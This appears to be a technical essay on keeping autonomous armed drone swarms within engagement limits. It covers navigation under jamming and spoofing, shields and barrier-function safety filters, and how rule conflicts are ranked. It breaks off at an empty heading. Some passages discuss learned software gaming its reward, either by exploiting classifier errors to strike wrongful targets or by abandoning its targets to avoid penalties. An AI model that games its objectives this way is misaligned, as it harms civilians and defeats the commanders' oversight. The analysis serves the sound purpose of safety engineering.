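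The minimum distance between a target and the hospital must also grow, though it needs no allowance for stopping. After ten minutes it would be 660 meters, plus any error in measuring the target's position relative to the drone. If one camera image shows both the tank and the hospital, and the drone's software recognizes the hospital, the drone can measure the distance between them without knowing its own position on the map.

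An error of 1 percent is also optimistic for a drone that knows only its heading and airspeed, because an unmeasured wind of 5 meters per second would carry it 300 meters off course every minute.

### Drones that came down in Finland and the Baltic states

Wind and jamming together brought four Ukrainian military drones into Finland in March and April 2026, according to findings that Finnish police and border guards published on September 9 (Lehto, 2026, *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace*). The authorities had detected strong jamming in the eastern Gulf of Finland at the time and found that nobody had aimed the drones at Finland. Kurs' *Finland completes investigation into incidents involving Ukrainian UAVs* reports that the wind blew almost from the south, which fits a drift toward the Finnish side of the gulf.

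Demokraatti's *Suomeen harhautuneissa drooneissa räjähteitä* (2026) reports that all four drones carried explosives, but only one exploded as it came down. Nobody was hurt. Militarnyi's *Finland Identifies Downed Ukrainian Drones in March as Chaika Decoy Drones* (2026) identifies the drones that crashed in late March as Chaika decoys, which a Finnish fighter pilot had mistaken for a larger strike drone. Decoys may have simpler navigation than strike drones, so their errors may not be typical.

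Finland has made the clearest official finding. Estonia established less about a drone that came down in a field in Tartu County on August 24, 2025. Two days later, the head of its security service, Margo Palloson, gave reporters the preliminary explanation that Russia had diverted the drone "using GPS jamming and other electronic means", as quoted in LRT's *Suspected Ukrainian drone wreck found in Estonia* (2025). But when prosecutors closed the case in December, investigators had established only that the drone was probably Ukrainian. According to ComplexDiscovery, they could not determine its exact route or whose actions had brought it to Estonia, and further evidence would have required legal assistance from Russia.

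Many more drones followed. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) covers January 2025 to May 2026 and includes both Russian and Ukrainian drones. In March 2026, drones entered all three Baltic states within about 48 hours. Latvia's armed forces identified the wreckage of one as Ukrainian. Their statement, *Work at the site of the crashed drone in Latvia has been completed* (2026), adds that Russian electronic warfare can change a drone's flight path, but does not establish that this happened here. RBC-Ukraine's *Estonia names those responsible for drone incident and refutes Russia’s propaganda* (2026) quotes an Estonian defense ministry adviser telling reporters that the drones "either strayed off course or were diverted".

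Two drones then crashed near the same oil facility in Rēzekne, Latvia, on May 7 and 8. A Ukrainian official blamed Russian spoofing (Höller, 2026, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*). Latvian military experts suggested that artificial intelligence, along with spoofing, may explain why both came down in the same place (Kyiv Post, *Latvia Suggests AI May Have Redirected Ukrainian Drones*). Even if they are wrong, a drone that recognizes fuel tanks by sight but has a false position could attack similar tanks in the wrong country, violating its geofence while still obeying its limit on target type.

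On May 19, a Romanian fighter shot down another drone over Estonia amid what the Estonian Defence Forces described as Russian spoofing and jamming (*Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace*, 2026). The problem has continued, and at least four drones reportedly strayed into Baltic airspace in one night in November (Sytas and Golubkova, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, 2026).

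Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, accused Russia of redirecting the drones "deliberately", according to Naharnet. ComplexDiscovery considers the intent unproven, since the crossings could be a side effect of protecting Russian ports and refineries. The public evidence for spoofing is weaker than that for jamming, because it comes mainly from officials' statements rather than completed investigations.

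None of these accounts establishes whether the drones had geofences, but they show that drones can lose the accurate position a geofence needs. A boundary along the Finnish coast would have been useless to a drone without an accurate position. A rule to disarm the warhead after a set time without a trusted position could have worked.

### Finding a position without satellites

Inertial navigation uses motion sensors to add up every acceleration and turn since the last fix. Nobody can jam it from outside, but small errors accumulate quickly. If an accelerometer has a constant error, the position error is:

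position error = ½ × accelerometer error × time²

A constant accelerometer error of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, produces a position error of 18 meters after one minute and 1,800 meters after ten. Inertial navigation with cheap sensors can therefore cover a short gap in the satellite signal but not a 40-minute mission.

A downward-facing camera slows the drift by tracking how the ground moves beneath the drone. This also shows when wind is pushing the drone off course, which airspeed alone cannot show. The error then grows roughly with the distance flown, as in the table above.

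Terrain matching compares the drone's sensor data with stored images or a map, so each match provides a new position fix and removes the accumulated error. In 2025, Carnegie Mellon University's TerraSLAM achieved an average error of 0.21 meters without satellites by linking a drone's own map of its surroundings to a 3D geographic model.

Militaries already use terrain matching. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia carried terrain images. A Ukrainian adviser has warned that Russia has added terrain matching to its long-range attack drones, according to *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026). This should make the drones harder to divert by jamming.

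A safety margin has to cover rare large errors, so it should not be based on the average error. Snow, smoke, darkness or a row of identical fields can cause a false match, and shelling can make a map out of date. If each of the twelve drones took one fix per second for 40 minutes, the swarm would take 28,800 fixes. If one in 10,000 were a false match, there would be about three false matches. Testers should therefore publish the largest errors and how often they occur, measured over terrain like the mission's.

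Software can reject many false fixes by comparing them with another source. A drone flying at 25 meters per second cannot move 300 meters in one second, so a jump that large means a fix is wrong. A gradual drift is harder to detect, and the other source must be independent of the satellite signal. If the software keeps correcting its inertial estimate with satellite positions, a false signal will shift both estimates in the same wrong direction.

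The comparison must also tolerate the other source's drift. After 8 kilometers at 1 percent, the two positions could differ by 80 meters without any spoofing, so a false signal that shifts the position by 70 meters would pass. The margin therefore has to cover the errors that the checks can miss:

margin = stopping distance + largest undetected position error

Frequent terrain fixes help here too, because they allow a stricter comparison.

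Young and colleagues, writing about NASA's Safeguard monitor, argue that satellite navigation alone cannot guarantee containment, and that a monitor needs a better position source than the autopilot it checks. For their tests, they added Locata, a network of small ground transmitters that works independently of GPS. Such transmitters are a sensible solution at an airport or a test range, but a military force cannot count on being able to install them around a hospital behind enemy lines.

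Authenticated signals counter spoofing more directly. On July 24, 2025, Europe's Galileo system launched a service that lets receivers verify that navigation data are authentic, according to Grey Dynamics' *Russian Jamming and Spoofing Threatens the Baltics*. This makes it harder to pass off fake data as genuine. However, a receiver calculates its position from signal arrival times as well as data, and authenticating the data does not prove that the signal arrived by a direct path. Authentication also does not prevent jamming, because a receiver cannot verify a signal it cannot detect.

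For the twelve drones, the best combination is probably terrain matching for regular position fixes, inertial and camera navigation between fixes, and satellite positions only when they agree with the other methods. Over the sea or featureless snow, where terrain matching fails, the permitted area would have to shrink.

### Checking positions across the swarm

Drones in a swarm can also check each other's reported positions by measuring the distances between them, for example by radio. Suppose drone 7 in a swarm of twelve reports a position 400 meters east of its real one. A neighbor directly to its west measures a distance of 1,000 meters, but their reported positions are 1,400 meters apart. If the measured and reported distances among the other eleven drones all match, drone 7's reported position is the wrong one.

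Two drones alone could detect that one of them had the wrong position, but not which one. The size of the mismatch also depends on the neighbor's direction. A neighbor 1,000 meters north of drone 7 would find a mismatch of only 77 meters, so each drone needs neighbors on several sides.

Sharing data can also spread errors. Suppose each drone compares its satellite position with its camera-based estimate, and the swarm averages the twelve differences to correct every drone's drift. One receiver with an error of 600 meters would shift all twelve positions by 50 meters, five times the allowance. If the swarm used the median difference instead, one bad receiver would have little effect. The drones should therefore test shared data before using it.

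Even a careful check of the distances between drones can miss an error that all the drones share. If every reported position shifts 600 meters east, those distances stay the same. They determine the swarm's shape but not its location, so at least some drones need a position fix from the terrain or another outside reference. Spoofing doesn't always produce a uniform shift, though. If one false signal made all the receivers report nearly the same position, drones that were really a kilometer apart would detect the mismatch immediately.

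The drones also have to be close enough to measure the distances accurately. With ultra-wideband radio, which times very short pulses, groups of five or more drones can reduce their position errors to between 0.5 and 1 meter, but only over distances of up to about 200 meters. Twelve drones spread evenly over 12 square kilometers are roughly a kilometer apart. Flying closer together would slow the search. Sharing data also depends on radio links, which the enemy may also jam.

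### Hold fire, go home or land

The invented order does not specify what a drone should do when its position is uncertain. The drone could hold fire, fly home or land, and a planner should choose the default before launch.

A drone that loses its position should first hold fire, which it can do without knowing where it is. But it keeps flying, so it may still drift over a hospital, and the enemy can prevent strikes by jamming satellite navigation. Such jamming also weakens the supporters' argument that limits stored on board still work when the radio link is jammed, because a drone can't apply a geofence without a position. A swarm that relies on satellites still depends on a vulnerable signal, so the argument holds only if the swarm can navigate well without them.

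A drone needs an estimate of its position to fly home. An 80-meter error hardly matters on the return flight, but a spoofed position could send an armed drone to a town many kilometers away. The drone should therefore navigate by sensors that there is still reason to trust, and start home early. In the example with 1 percent drift, a drone whose home is on the far side of the hospital has to cross to that side within about 28 minutes of its last trusted fix.

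Landing stops the drift, but the drone could come down anywhere within its position error, perhaps on a road, with its warhead on board. According to Kurs, Finnish authorities had to destroy three of the four drones with controlled explosions.

A planner could combine the three responses by adding a few sentences to the order:

If a drone's position sources disagree, it should hold fire. If they still disagree after two minutes, it should make its warhead safe and fly home without satellite navigation. If the enlarged keep-out areas block every route home, it should land where its camera shows no people or buildings.

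A jammed drone with good terrain fixes could still continue its mission. The two-minute delay is a compromise, because a shorter one would end more missions over brief faults and a longer one would leave an armed drone in the air with a doubtful position. Commanders could reasonably accept a longer delay over empty country than near a hospital. They should also decide whether to hold fire when their own troops are under attack, since holding fire by default could get soldiers killed.

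Engineers can test such rules on a closed range without transmitting false signals. They would fly the drones with inert weapons, withhold position data from the software or feed it false positions, and track the aircraft independently from the ground. The most important measurement would be how often a drone's true position error exceeds its estimate of the largest possible error, because every enlarged boundary depends on that estimate. On some flights, engineers should shift all twelve drones' reported positions by the same amount, since the drones cannot detect that shift by measuring the distances between them.

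## Keeping learned swarm behavior within formal limits

A drone with an accurate position fix can still break a limit if its behavior was learned in training rather than programmed. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions in a simulator, receives points for the results and gradually favors the actions that earn the most. Developers can deduct points whenever a drone enters the 500-meter circle around the hospital. This makes the software less likely to steer a drone into the circle but does not rule it out.

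A heavier penalty can also backfire. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of simulated robots to cross four small mazes, with a range of penalties for collisions. With the simplest learning method, even large penalties did not guarantee that the robots would stop colliding. In two of the mazes, the robots learned to avoid the penalty by giving up on their targets.

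More testing does not turn this tendency into a guarantee. If the drones completed three million simulated missions without a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as one in a million missions, at 95 percent confidence. An enemy will also try to create situations the developers did not simulate.

### How a shield works

A shield is a component that blocks or replaces the unsafe actions that learned software chooses. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, developed the method for a single learner:

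1. Engineers write a model of what each action can lead to. The model can be coarse, but it has to include everything that could really happen.
2. They state the rule in temporal logic, and software translates it into an automaton that tracks whether the rule still holds.
3. Software finds every state from which the learner can keep the rule, whatever happens next. It removes the states that break the rule, then those from which events could force the learner into a removed state, and repeats this until nothing changes.
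4. During training and afterwards, the shield blocks any action that could lead out of the remaining set, and allows all others.

Because of the third step, a shield does more than check boundaries. In an example by Alshiekh and colleagues, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before the edge. The set therefore excludes a fast car near the edge, even though it is still on solid ground. A shield removes some of the learned software's options but leaves it in control, unlike a monitor that hands the aircraft over to a backup controller.

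### Two drones and one forbidden cell

Suppose two fixed-wing drones, A and B, enter a small grid at opposite corners, with a hospital (H) in the middle:

```
A  .  .
.  H  .
.  .  B
```

At every step, each drone must move one cell up, down, left or right, and it cannot reverse direction. The rule requires both drones to stay on the grid and out of H, and never to collide by entering the same cell or swapping cells.

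A can start by going right or down, and B by going left or up, so there are four possible first moves:

| A | B | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Left | Both circle the hospital clockwise and never meet |
| Down | Up | Both circle counterclockwise and never meet |
| Right | Up | They collide in the top right corner on the second step |
| Down | Left | They collide in the bottom left corner on the second step |

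None of the four breaks the rule on the first step. But after "right" and "up", both drones are heading for the same corner, and their only alternatives are to enter the hospital cell or leave the grid. A simple collision check would detect this too late. A shield blocks that first move because it leads to a state from which the drones can no longer keep the rule.

A state consists of each drone's position and direction. Of the 224 states that obey the rule, the set contains only the 112 in which both drones circle the same way.

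### From two drones to twelve

A central shield checks all the drones' moves together. In the grid above, it would allow the first two combinations and block the others. If each drone has five actions (four moves and hovering), two drones have 25 joint actions in every state, four have 625, and twelve have 5¹², or about 244 million. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not build a central shield for more than two robots in their mazes.

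They therefore gave each area its own shield, which covers only the robots inside it. A robot can cross a border only if the shields on both sides allow it, and otherwise stays where it is. This worked for four robots, but it can slow robots down. In one maze, pairs of robots took an average of 11.0 steps to reach their targets without a shield, 12.1 with a central shield and 13.2 with area shields. But in two other mazes, both kinds of shield shortened the routes. A fixed-wing drone can't wait at a border, so its shields would have to account for blocked crossings in advance.

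With a shield on each drone, no shield has to cover all the joint actions. But if A's shield is built without assumptions about B, it must block both of A's first moves, because each would lead to a collision with one of B's. B's shield must block B's first moves for the same reason, so neither drone can move even though a safe plan exists.

The solution is to have the drones guarantee some of their behavior. If drone A's shield enforces "always fly clockwise", drone B's shield can assume this and permit the clockwise move. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, order the learners so that each relies only on guarantees from those before it. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also allow guarantees that depend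 on each other, because their software checks all the guarantees together before training.

In three of the six simulated tasks, no set of shields without promises could enforce the chosen rule. In the others, promises improved the robots' scores and brought them close to those of a central shield. Searching for promises takes a lot of computation, however. In the largest cases, the software examined up to 12,001 combinations and certified at most 390. The standard versions of two of the tasks have only two and three robots, far fewer than a swarm of twelve.

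Certified promises suit a swarm whose communications are jammed because the drones do not have to negotiate in flight. But the proof applies only if every drone behaves as promised. If enemy fire damages drone A and it turns the wrong way, drone B may have no safe move left.

### Barrier functions for continuous motion

Real drones do not move from cell to cell. For continuous motion, engineers use control barrier functions. They choose a quantity *h* that is positive while the drone is safe and zero at the limit, such as the drone's distance from the hospital minus 500 meters. The drone must then always satisfy:

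rate of change of *h* + α × *h* ≥ 0

The condition means that a drone must approach the circle more slowly as it gets closer, and α sets how strict this limit is. With α = 0.2 per second, a drone 100 meters outside the circle may approach it at up to 20 meters per second, and a drone 50 meters outside at up to 10. At the edge, it may not move any closer. A drone that starts outside the circle and always satisfies the condition never enters it.

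A drone flying straight at the circle at 25 meters per second would have to start slowing down 125 meters away, twice the distance it needs to stop with full braking. But it slows gradually and can still fly along the boundary.

A safety filter changes the learned software's commands as little as necessary to satisfy this condition, both for the circle and for every pair of drones. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt tested a similar method on wheeled robots. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) reports that a central computer took 0.3 milliseconds to calculate the changes for three drones and 16.9 milliseconds for twenty, which is a third of the time available between commands. The computer also needs every drone's position and intended action, and an enemy can cut off this information by jamming.

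A filter on each drone avoids this dependence. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (Horaira, 2026) uses a geometric rule instead of a barrier function. Each drone draws a line halfway between itself and every nearby drone and stays on its own side, with a buffer for its size and for errors in its movement. It only has to sense where its neighbors are, so it needs no radio to avoid them. This method also relies on the other drones staying on their side.

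### What learned barriers guarantee

Finding a suitable *h* for many fast aircraft is hard, so some researchers train a neural network to represent it. The guarantee then holds only if the network satisfies the barrier condition in every state the drones can reach, but training checks only a sample of them. *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions*, a 2025 paper on such networks, also assumes that only neighbors within a certain radius affect a drone's safety. For two drones that fly at each other at 25 meters per second, with the braking and half-second delay used earlier, that radius must be at least 150 meters.

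Computers issue commands in steps, which adds a further difficulty. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (2025) explains that the condition for motion in steps can be a more complicated function of the drone's commands, which makes a valid *h* harder to construct.

Gadipudi and colleagues tried to train the learned software to avoid unsafe commands itself so that they could remove the filter after training. When they simply switched the filter off, simulated drones trained with one standard learning method collided in 98 percent of episodes. During training, the filter had turned many dangerous commands into the same safe movement, so the software never lost points for choosing them. The software had also rarely encountered a near-collision.

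To fix this, they trained the software only on the commands that the drones actually carried out, and added artificial near-collisions in which it learned to copy the filter's response. They also proved that if the software breaks the barrier condition by at most *e* meters per second, *h* never falls below −*e*/α. With α = 0.2 and an error of 1 meter per second, a drone would enter the circle by at most 5 meters, however long it flew. Planners could allow for that by making the circle slightly larger.

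The proof applies to a simplified drone that can change its velocity instantly. For drones that have to accelerate and brake, the proven error could use up most of the safety margin, so Gadipudi and colleagues measured safety by experiment instead.

### Results in simulation and in flight

Only one of the following studies, *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) by Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, used a full-size aircraft. Its filter constrained a human pilot flying a modified F-16 in September 2024. The researchers instructed the pilot to try to break through a geofence, altitude limits and acceleration limits. The pilot is a reasonable substitute for learned software that makes bad choices, since the filter treats commands from either one the same way.

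| Study and method | Group | Setting | Violations | Cost to the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElSayed-Aly and colleagues: area shields | 4 robots | Simulation | No collisions in 20,000 training episodes of either task; about 207 and 14,419 without shields | Lower score in one of two tasks |
| Horaira: filter on each drone | Up to 300 drones | Simulation | Overlaps in 5 of 21,088 runs; collisions in all 720 runs without the filter | 14–23% more time to get into formation |
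| Gadipudi and colleagues: filter removed after training | 1 or 3 drones | Simulation | No collisions in 1,800 episodes | 5–7% of drones missed their goals in the most crowded setting |
| The same software | 20 drones | Simulation | Collisions in 3.3% of episodes with random routes | Under 1% missed their goals |
| The same software | 3 or 5 small drones | Laboratory flight | 17 of 18 flights completed without contact | Not measured separately |
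| Singletary and colleagues: filter on a piloted jet | 1 F-16 | Flight | Geofence and altitude limits held in all 14 tests; brief excesses over the acceleration limit | Mild up-and-down motion near the altitude limits |

Horaira's controller uses settings that software tuned in advance, not a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The result therefore shows what a filter can do for a large group, but not how well one constrains a learned policy.

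Zero observed failures also don't rule out a significant failure rate. Gadipudi and colleagues ran 300 episodes in each of six settings, so the true collision rate in any one setting could be as high as 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. For the F-16, 14 successes in 14 tests are compatible with a failure rate of 19 percent. The swarm software had trained with only three drones and performed worse with twenty, so results from small swarms may not hold for larger ones.

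Most of these violations are collisions between vehicles or with obstacles. An obstacle resembles a no-fly zone, but the F-16 tests are the only flights in the table with a geofence. No study in the table flew a dozen full-size drones with learned behavior near a geofence.

### What the guarantees depend on

The filter's model of motion has to match the aircraft. Suppose a filter with α = 0.2 does not account for a 5-meter-per-second wind blowing toward the hospital. The drone may satisfy the barrier condition in the model while its actual motion violates the condition by 5 meters per second, and it could end up 25 meters inside the circle. Singletary and colleagues saw a small effect of this kind. Their model simplified how the F-16 responds to commands, so the measured acceleration briefly exceeded the 4 g limit even though the commands did not.

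A shield also needs accurate information about the drones' state. Horaira assumes that the drones sense each other's positions exactly and notes that the buffer would have to grow to allow for any error. In the flights by Gadipudi and colleagues, a motion-capture system supplied the positions and a ground computer ran the software, so the drones relied on outside equipment even with "no communication" between them. If satellite signals were spoofed, a shield that relied on them would keep the drones out of the wrong circle and could let them enter the prohibited one.

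Central shields depend most on communication. If a message arrives two seconds late, a drone flying at 25 meters per second is 50 meters from its reported position, and two approaching drones may be 100 meters closer together than the shield calculates. Shields with certified promises need less communication, but each drone must still have enough information to work out which actions its promise allows.

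Finally, at least one safe action has to exist. Horaira proves that the drones cannot collide as long as each has a safe region to move into. In a dense crowd, movement errors can push two drones so close together that one has no safe region. The filter then picks the least bad option, and the proof no longer applies. The overlaps in 5 of 21,088 runs happened when drones had no safe region or movement errors were large. Drones that cannot stop at once can also be left without a safe action when they are already flying too fast toward an obstacle.

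Singletary and colleagues dealt with this by planning an escape. Their filter predicts what would happen if the F-16 made a level 180-degree turn. As the predicted turn comes closer to violating a limit, the filter gradually replaces the pilot's commands with those for the turn. The aircraft therefore always has an escape if it starts in a safe state and the model is accurate. In a swarm, each drone's escape turn would also have to avoid the other drones, but Singletary and colleagues left avoiding nearby aircraft to future work.

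### The gap at weapon release

Learned software can control weapons as well as flight. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes simulated fighters whose software learns when to fire a cannon and how to roll, pitch, turn and use the throttle. A shield could block the command to fire whenever the target is inside the hospital circle. The drone would always have a permitted action, because it can hold its fire.

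A shield that enforced the limit on target type would still depend on the classifier, and training could make the classifier's mistakes more common. Software rewarded for strikes may learn to approach vehicles from angles that make the classifier label them as armor, whether or not they are. The rate of wrongful strikes could then exceed the classifier's error rate in ordinary tests.

*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) compares learning methods for strike planning that choose routes, weapons and when to commit to an attack or stand down. Some kept average risk within a limit but exceeded it in one scenario. For example, an average risk of 3 percent over ten scenarios permits a risk of 30 percent in one and none in the others. A method that restricted the software to plans that passed a separate risk model's check stayed within the limit in every scenario.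 But that risk model was itself learned, and none of the methods reliably solved the problem of exploring alternative plans.

Another approach checks AI agents that do the work of military staff. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos et al., 2026) reports simulations in which violations got through in most missions without a shield and in none with one. Each time the shield blocked an action, it recorded which written rule the action would have broken. Such records would help the reviewers and investigators on whom supporters of written limits rely. However, these agents handle orders and information, and do not have to recognize a tank from the air.

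Developers can promise less when no shield checks the final action. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that a system whose behavior involves chance cannot be guaranteed to meet a requirement on every run, only with a stated probability. For the twelve drones, a shield on weapon release could enforce the hospital circle and the time window on every attempt, provided the positions are correct and the clock works. Even with a shield, developers could offer only an error rate for the "armored vehicles only" rule.

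None of these studies measured that rate for armed drones with learned behavior. To measure it, testers could reward the software for strikes with inert weapons and train it at length against the shield, among military and civilian vehicles. Observers on the ground would record what each target was. If wrongful strikes became more common as training continued, the software would be learning to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

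## When mission goals and engagement limits conflict

A drone with a shield on its weapon release can always obey the engagement limits by holding its fire. But if all twelve drones do this, they won't stop the armored vehicles. Programmers therefore have to decide what the software should do when it can't achieve the goal within the limits.

### Three kinds of conflict

Some orders set goals that their own limits make impossible to meet. The twelve drones have to search the whole box but stay at least 500 meters from the center of the hospital. If their cameras can recognize a vehicle only within 400 meters, they cannot check the area within 100 meters of that center, so no flight plan satisfies the order.

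Sometimes the only plans that obey every limit achieve very little. If the enemy parks all its vehicles on hospital grounds, the drones can comply by circling for 40 minutes and returning without firing. The commander may well prefer that to breaking a limit, but should know before launch how likely it is.

A plan can also follow the wording of a limit but defeat its purpose. Suppose a drone strikes a tank 510 meters from the center of the hospital with a warhead that throws fragments 200 meters. The tank is outside the circle, but fragments could land up to 190 meters inside it. Nothing makes the planner avoid this strike if a tank just outside the circle is worth as much as one two kilometers away.

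Engineers can reduce this problem by writing a limit in two parts, a threshold that must always hold and an objective that is desirable. Sogokon and colleagues cite spacecraft requirements of this kind, such as a pointing accuracy with a threshold of 1 degree and an objective of 0.08 degrees. For the hospital, the threshold could be 700 meters, which allows for the fragments, and the objective could be 1,000 meters. The drones would then choose whichever of two equally valuable tanks is farther from the hospital.

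### What a penalty permits

Suppose the hospital circle is a soft constraint with a 6-point penalty for entering, and each target is worth 10 points. If there is one target inside, the planner gains 4 points by entering, so it enters. With a 20-point penalty, it stays out for one target, breaks even with two, and enters for three, for a net gain of 10 points.

This resembles proportionality, in which a greater military advantage can justify more civilian harm. But the 20-point penalty for violating a limit doesn't depend on how many people a strike would hurt, so it is the same whether the hospital is full or empty.

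A large enough penalty works like a hard constraint. The order allows four strikes at 10 points each, so the swarm can earn at most 40 points, and a penalty of 41 keeps it out of the zone around the hospital. But this depends on the other numbers in the specification. If someone later doubles the value of each target to 20, perhaps without considering the hospital, three targets are worth 60 points and the drones enter the zone.

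If the software applies the penalty once per entry, the penalty does nothing to make a drone that has already entered leave or stay near the edge. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) discuss the same problem with speed limits for self-driving cars in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. They recommend measuring how long a car speeds, or both how long and by how much, so that a car that has to break the limit breaks it as little as possible.

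### Plans that break as little as possible

When no plan satisfies every rule, minimum-violation planning looks for the one that breaks the least important rules. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013) expresses each rule as a formula in linear temporal logic and assigns a reward for satisfying it. The software then finds the plan with the highest total reward.

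Checking every combination of *n* rules requires 2ⁿ searches, or about 9 × 10²¹ for the 73 formulas in the drone order. Tůmová and colleagues instead combine all the rules into one weighted automaton and search it once, but the automaton can still grow exponentially with the length of the formulas.

The method was tested on an invented military rescue in which two drones and a ground vehicle have to fight past seven enemy positions to free three captured friendly units. Each rescue is worth 10 points, and each vehicle brought home is worth 1. The vehicles cannot complete the whole mission, because two particular units cannot both be freed. The software's plan frees two of the three units and sacrifices one drone in a self-destructive attack.

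That trade is reasonable for an uncrewed aircraft, but the software would make the same trade with any rule given a low enough weight. If obeying "do not strike near the hospital" were worth 1 and stopping a vehicle were worth 10, the software would break the hospital rule to stop the vehicle.

Programmers can prevent such trades by giving each rule twice the weight of the one ranked below it. With five rules weighted 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, the top rule outweighs the other four together, which total 15. This produces a strict priority ordering, in which no combination of lower-ranked rules can outweigh a higher one. It works because each rule counts only once. If the planner counted every target separately, enough targets would outweigh any fixed weight.

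| Treatment of the hospital circle | One target inside | Three targets inside | No plan satisfies the whole order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | Stays out | Stays out | Returns no plan |
| Penalty of 6 | Enters | Enters | Chooses the cheapest violations |
| Penalty of 20 | Stays out | Enters | Chooses the cheapest violations |
| Strict priority over targets | Stays out | Stays out | Sacrifices lower-ranked rules first |

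Strict priority can also rule out a more effective plan because of a minor violation. Suppose one plan stops three vehicles but sends a drone 10 meters into the circle without firing, while another stops one vehicle and breaks no rule. Strict priority selects the second plan, although the brief incursion would probably hurt nobody. It would therefore make sense to rank the ban on strikes inside the circle above the mission's goal, but apply only a small penalty to flight near the edge.

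### Rulebooks

Censi and colleagues developed a more flexible kind of ordering, called a rulebook, for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule is a function that measures how badly a plan breaks it, and some rules rank above others. One plan is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on a higher-ranked rule.

Changing only the ranking of the rules can change what a car does. In one experiment, a car had to pass a stationary vehicle. When keeping clear of the vehicle ranked above staying in the lane, the car crossed the lane boundary. When the ranking was reversed, it stayed in its lane and passed too close to the vehicle.

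In another experiment, the car was traveling at 9.5 meters per second when two vehicles appeared about 12 meters ahead, too close for it to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the planner steered into the opposite lane, where the car had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When collisions that were the car's own fault ranked as worse, the planner kept it in its lane, even though the impact would be faster. The equivalent for drones would be a ranking that treats a harmless flight across the circle as worse than a harmful strike just outside it.

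Rulebooks have "no concept of infeasibility". Censi and colleagues argue that a car has to choose the least catastrophic option even when every option is bad. This is right for a car that cannot stop in time and for a damaged drone that has to come down somewhere. It is a poor principle for weapon release, because the least bad strike may still be unlawful and a drone that has not yet fired can nearly always hold its fire.

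### Telling the commander that an order is impossible

When an order is impossible, a planner with hard constraints is safer because it returns no plan, but the operator may not learn why. *FairFly* (Kurtz and Abbas, 2020) presents a planner for fleets of up to 20 drones, tested in simulation. It can rule out many missions at once, because drones that cannot complete a mission in the longest times allowed cannot complete it in shorter ones. The operator then learns that the mission will probably not work, but not which limit to change.

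Tůmová and colleagues cite several methods for handling a specification that a robot cannot satisfy. Some identify the parts that conflict, or determine whether the problem lies in the specification itself or in the particular robot and its surroundings. Others look for a similar specification that the robot can satisfy, or for the smallest set of obstacles to remove.

For the twelve drones, a useful message would be: "From outside the circle, no drone can see the ground within 100 meters of the hospital's center. Use longer-range cameras or leave this ground out of the search." The commander could then make the choice instead of the planner.

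Minimum-violation planning could help produce such messages, because it shows which rules the best available plan would break. It is probably safest to use it before launch to find conflicts in the order, then fly with the engagement limits as hard constraints. If conditions change in flight and the order becomes impossible, the drones should give up part of the goal rather than break a limit.

Commanders can also avoid some impossible orders by including alternatives. Sogokon and colleagues describe a planning study in which the mission is to destroy target 3 and either target 1 or target 2, since either pair would open a route for the infantry. If the drones cannot reach target 1 without breaking a limit, they still have a permitted way to open the route.

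### Who ranks the rules, and the case of self-defense

Censi and colleagues write that national or global regulations, rather than engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability after public debate, and that manufacturers should decide only the details. Their cars used about 15 rules, and they estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in a dozen priority groups.

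Armed forces already divide authority in a similar way, since commanders add rules for a mission to standing rules from above. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a rule at the bottom of a rulebook never reverses an existing preference between two plans, so a commander could add preferences there without weakening the limits set by headquarters.

But if a new limit at the bottom conflicts with any rule above it, including the mission's goal, the higher rule overrides it. If planners learn at 13:50 of a second hospital, they should add it to the map that the existing top-ranked rule uses instead of writing a new rule at the bottom.

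Self-defense is the hardest rule to place among a swarm's constraints. Under the US standing rules of engagement, commanders have an inherent right and duty to defend their units, which mission-specific rules do not remove. The no-strike procedure also allows exceptions when troops are taking fire from a listed place. But both rely on a person to recognize the attack and judge how much force is necessary.

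If programmers ranked "defend friendly troops" above the hospital rule, a drone could strike inside the circle whenever its software reported that troops were under fire. Suppose the software makes one false report per 100 flight hours. The twelve drones fly a combined eight hours per mission, so about 8 percent of missions would have at least one false report that lifts the hospital's protection.

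A safer design writes the exception into the formula but leaves the decision to a person:

□[0,60] (release → (distance(g, h) ≥ 500 ∨ override))

Here, ∨ means "or", and "override" is true only for a target that the commander has named in an authenticated message. The limit on target type still applies. If the enemy jams the message, the hospital stays protected, but soldiers under fire from its grounds may die. A commander who cannot accept that risk should keep other weapons ready to defend the soldiers. There is much less reason to let a drone override a limit to save itself, because nobody is on board.

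### Colonel Hamilton's thought experiment

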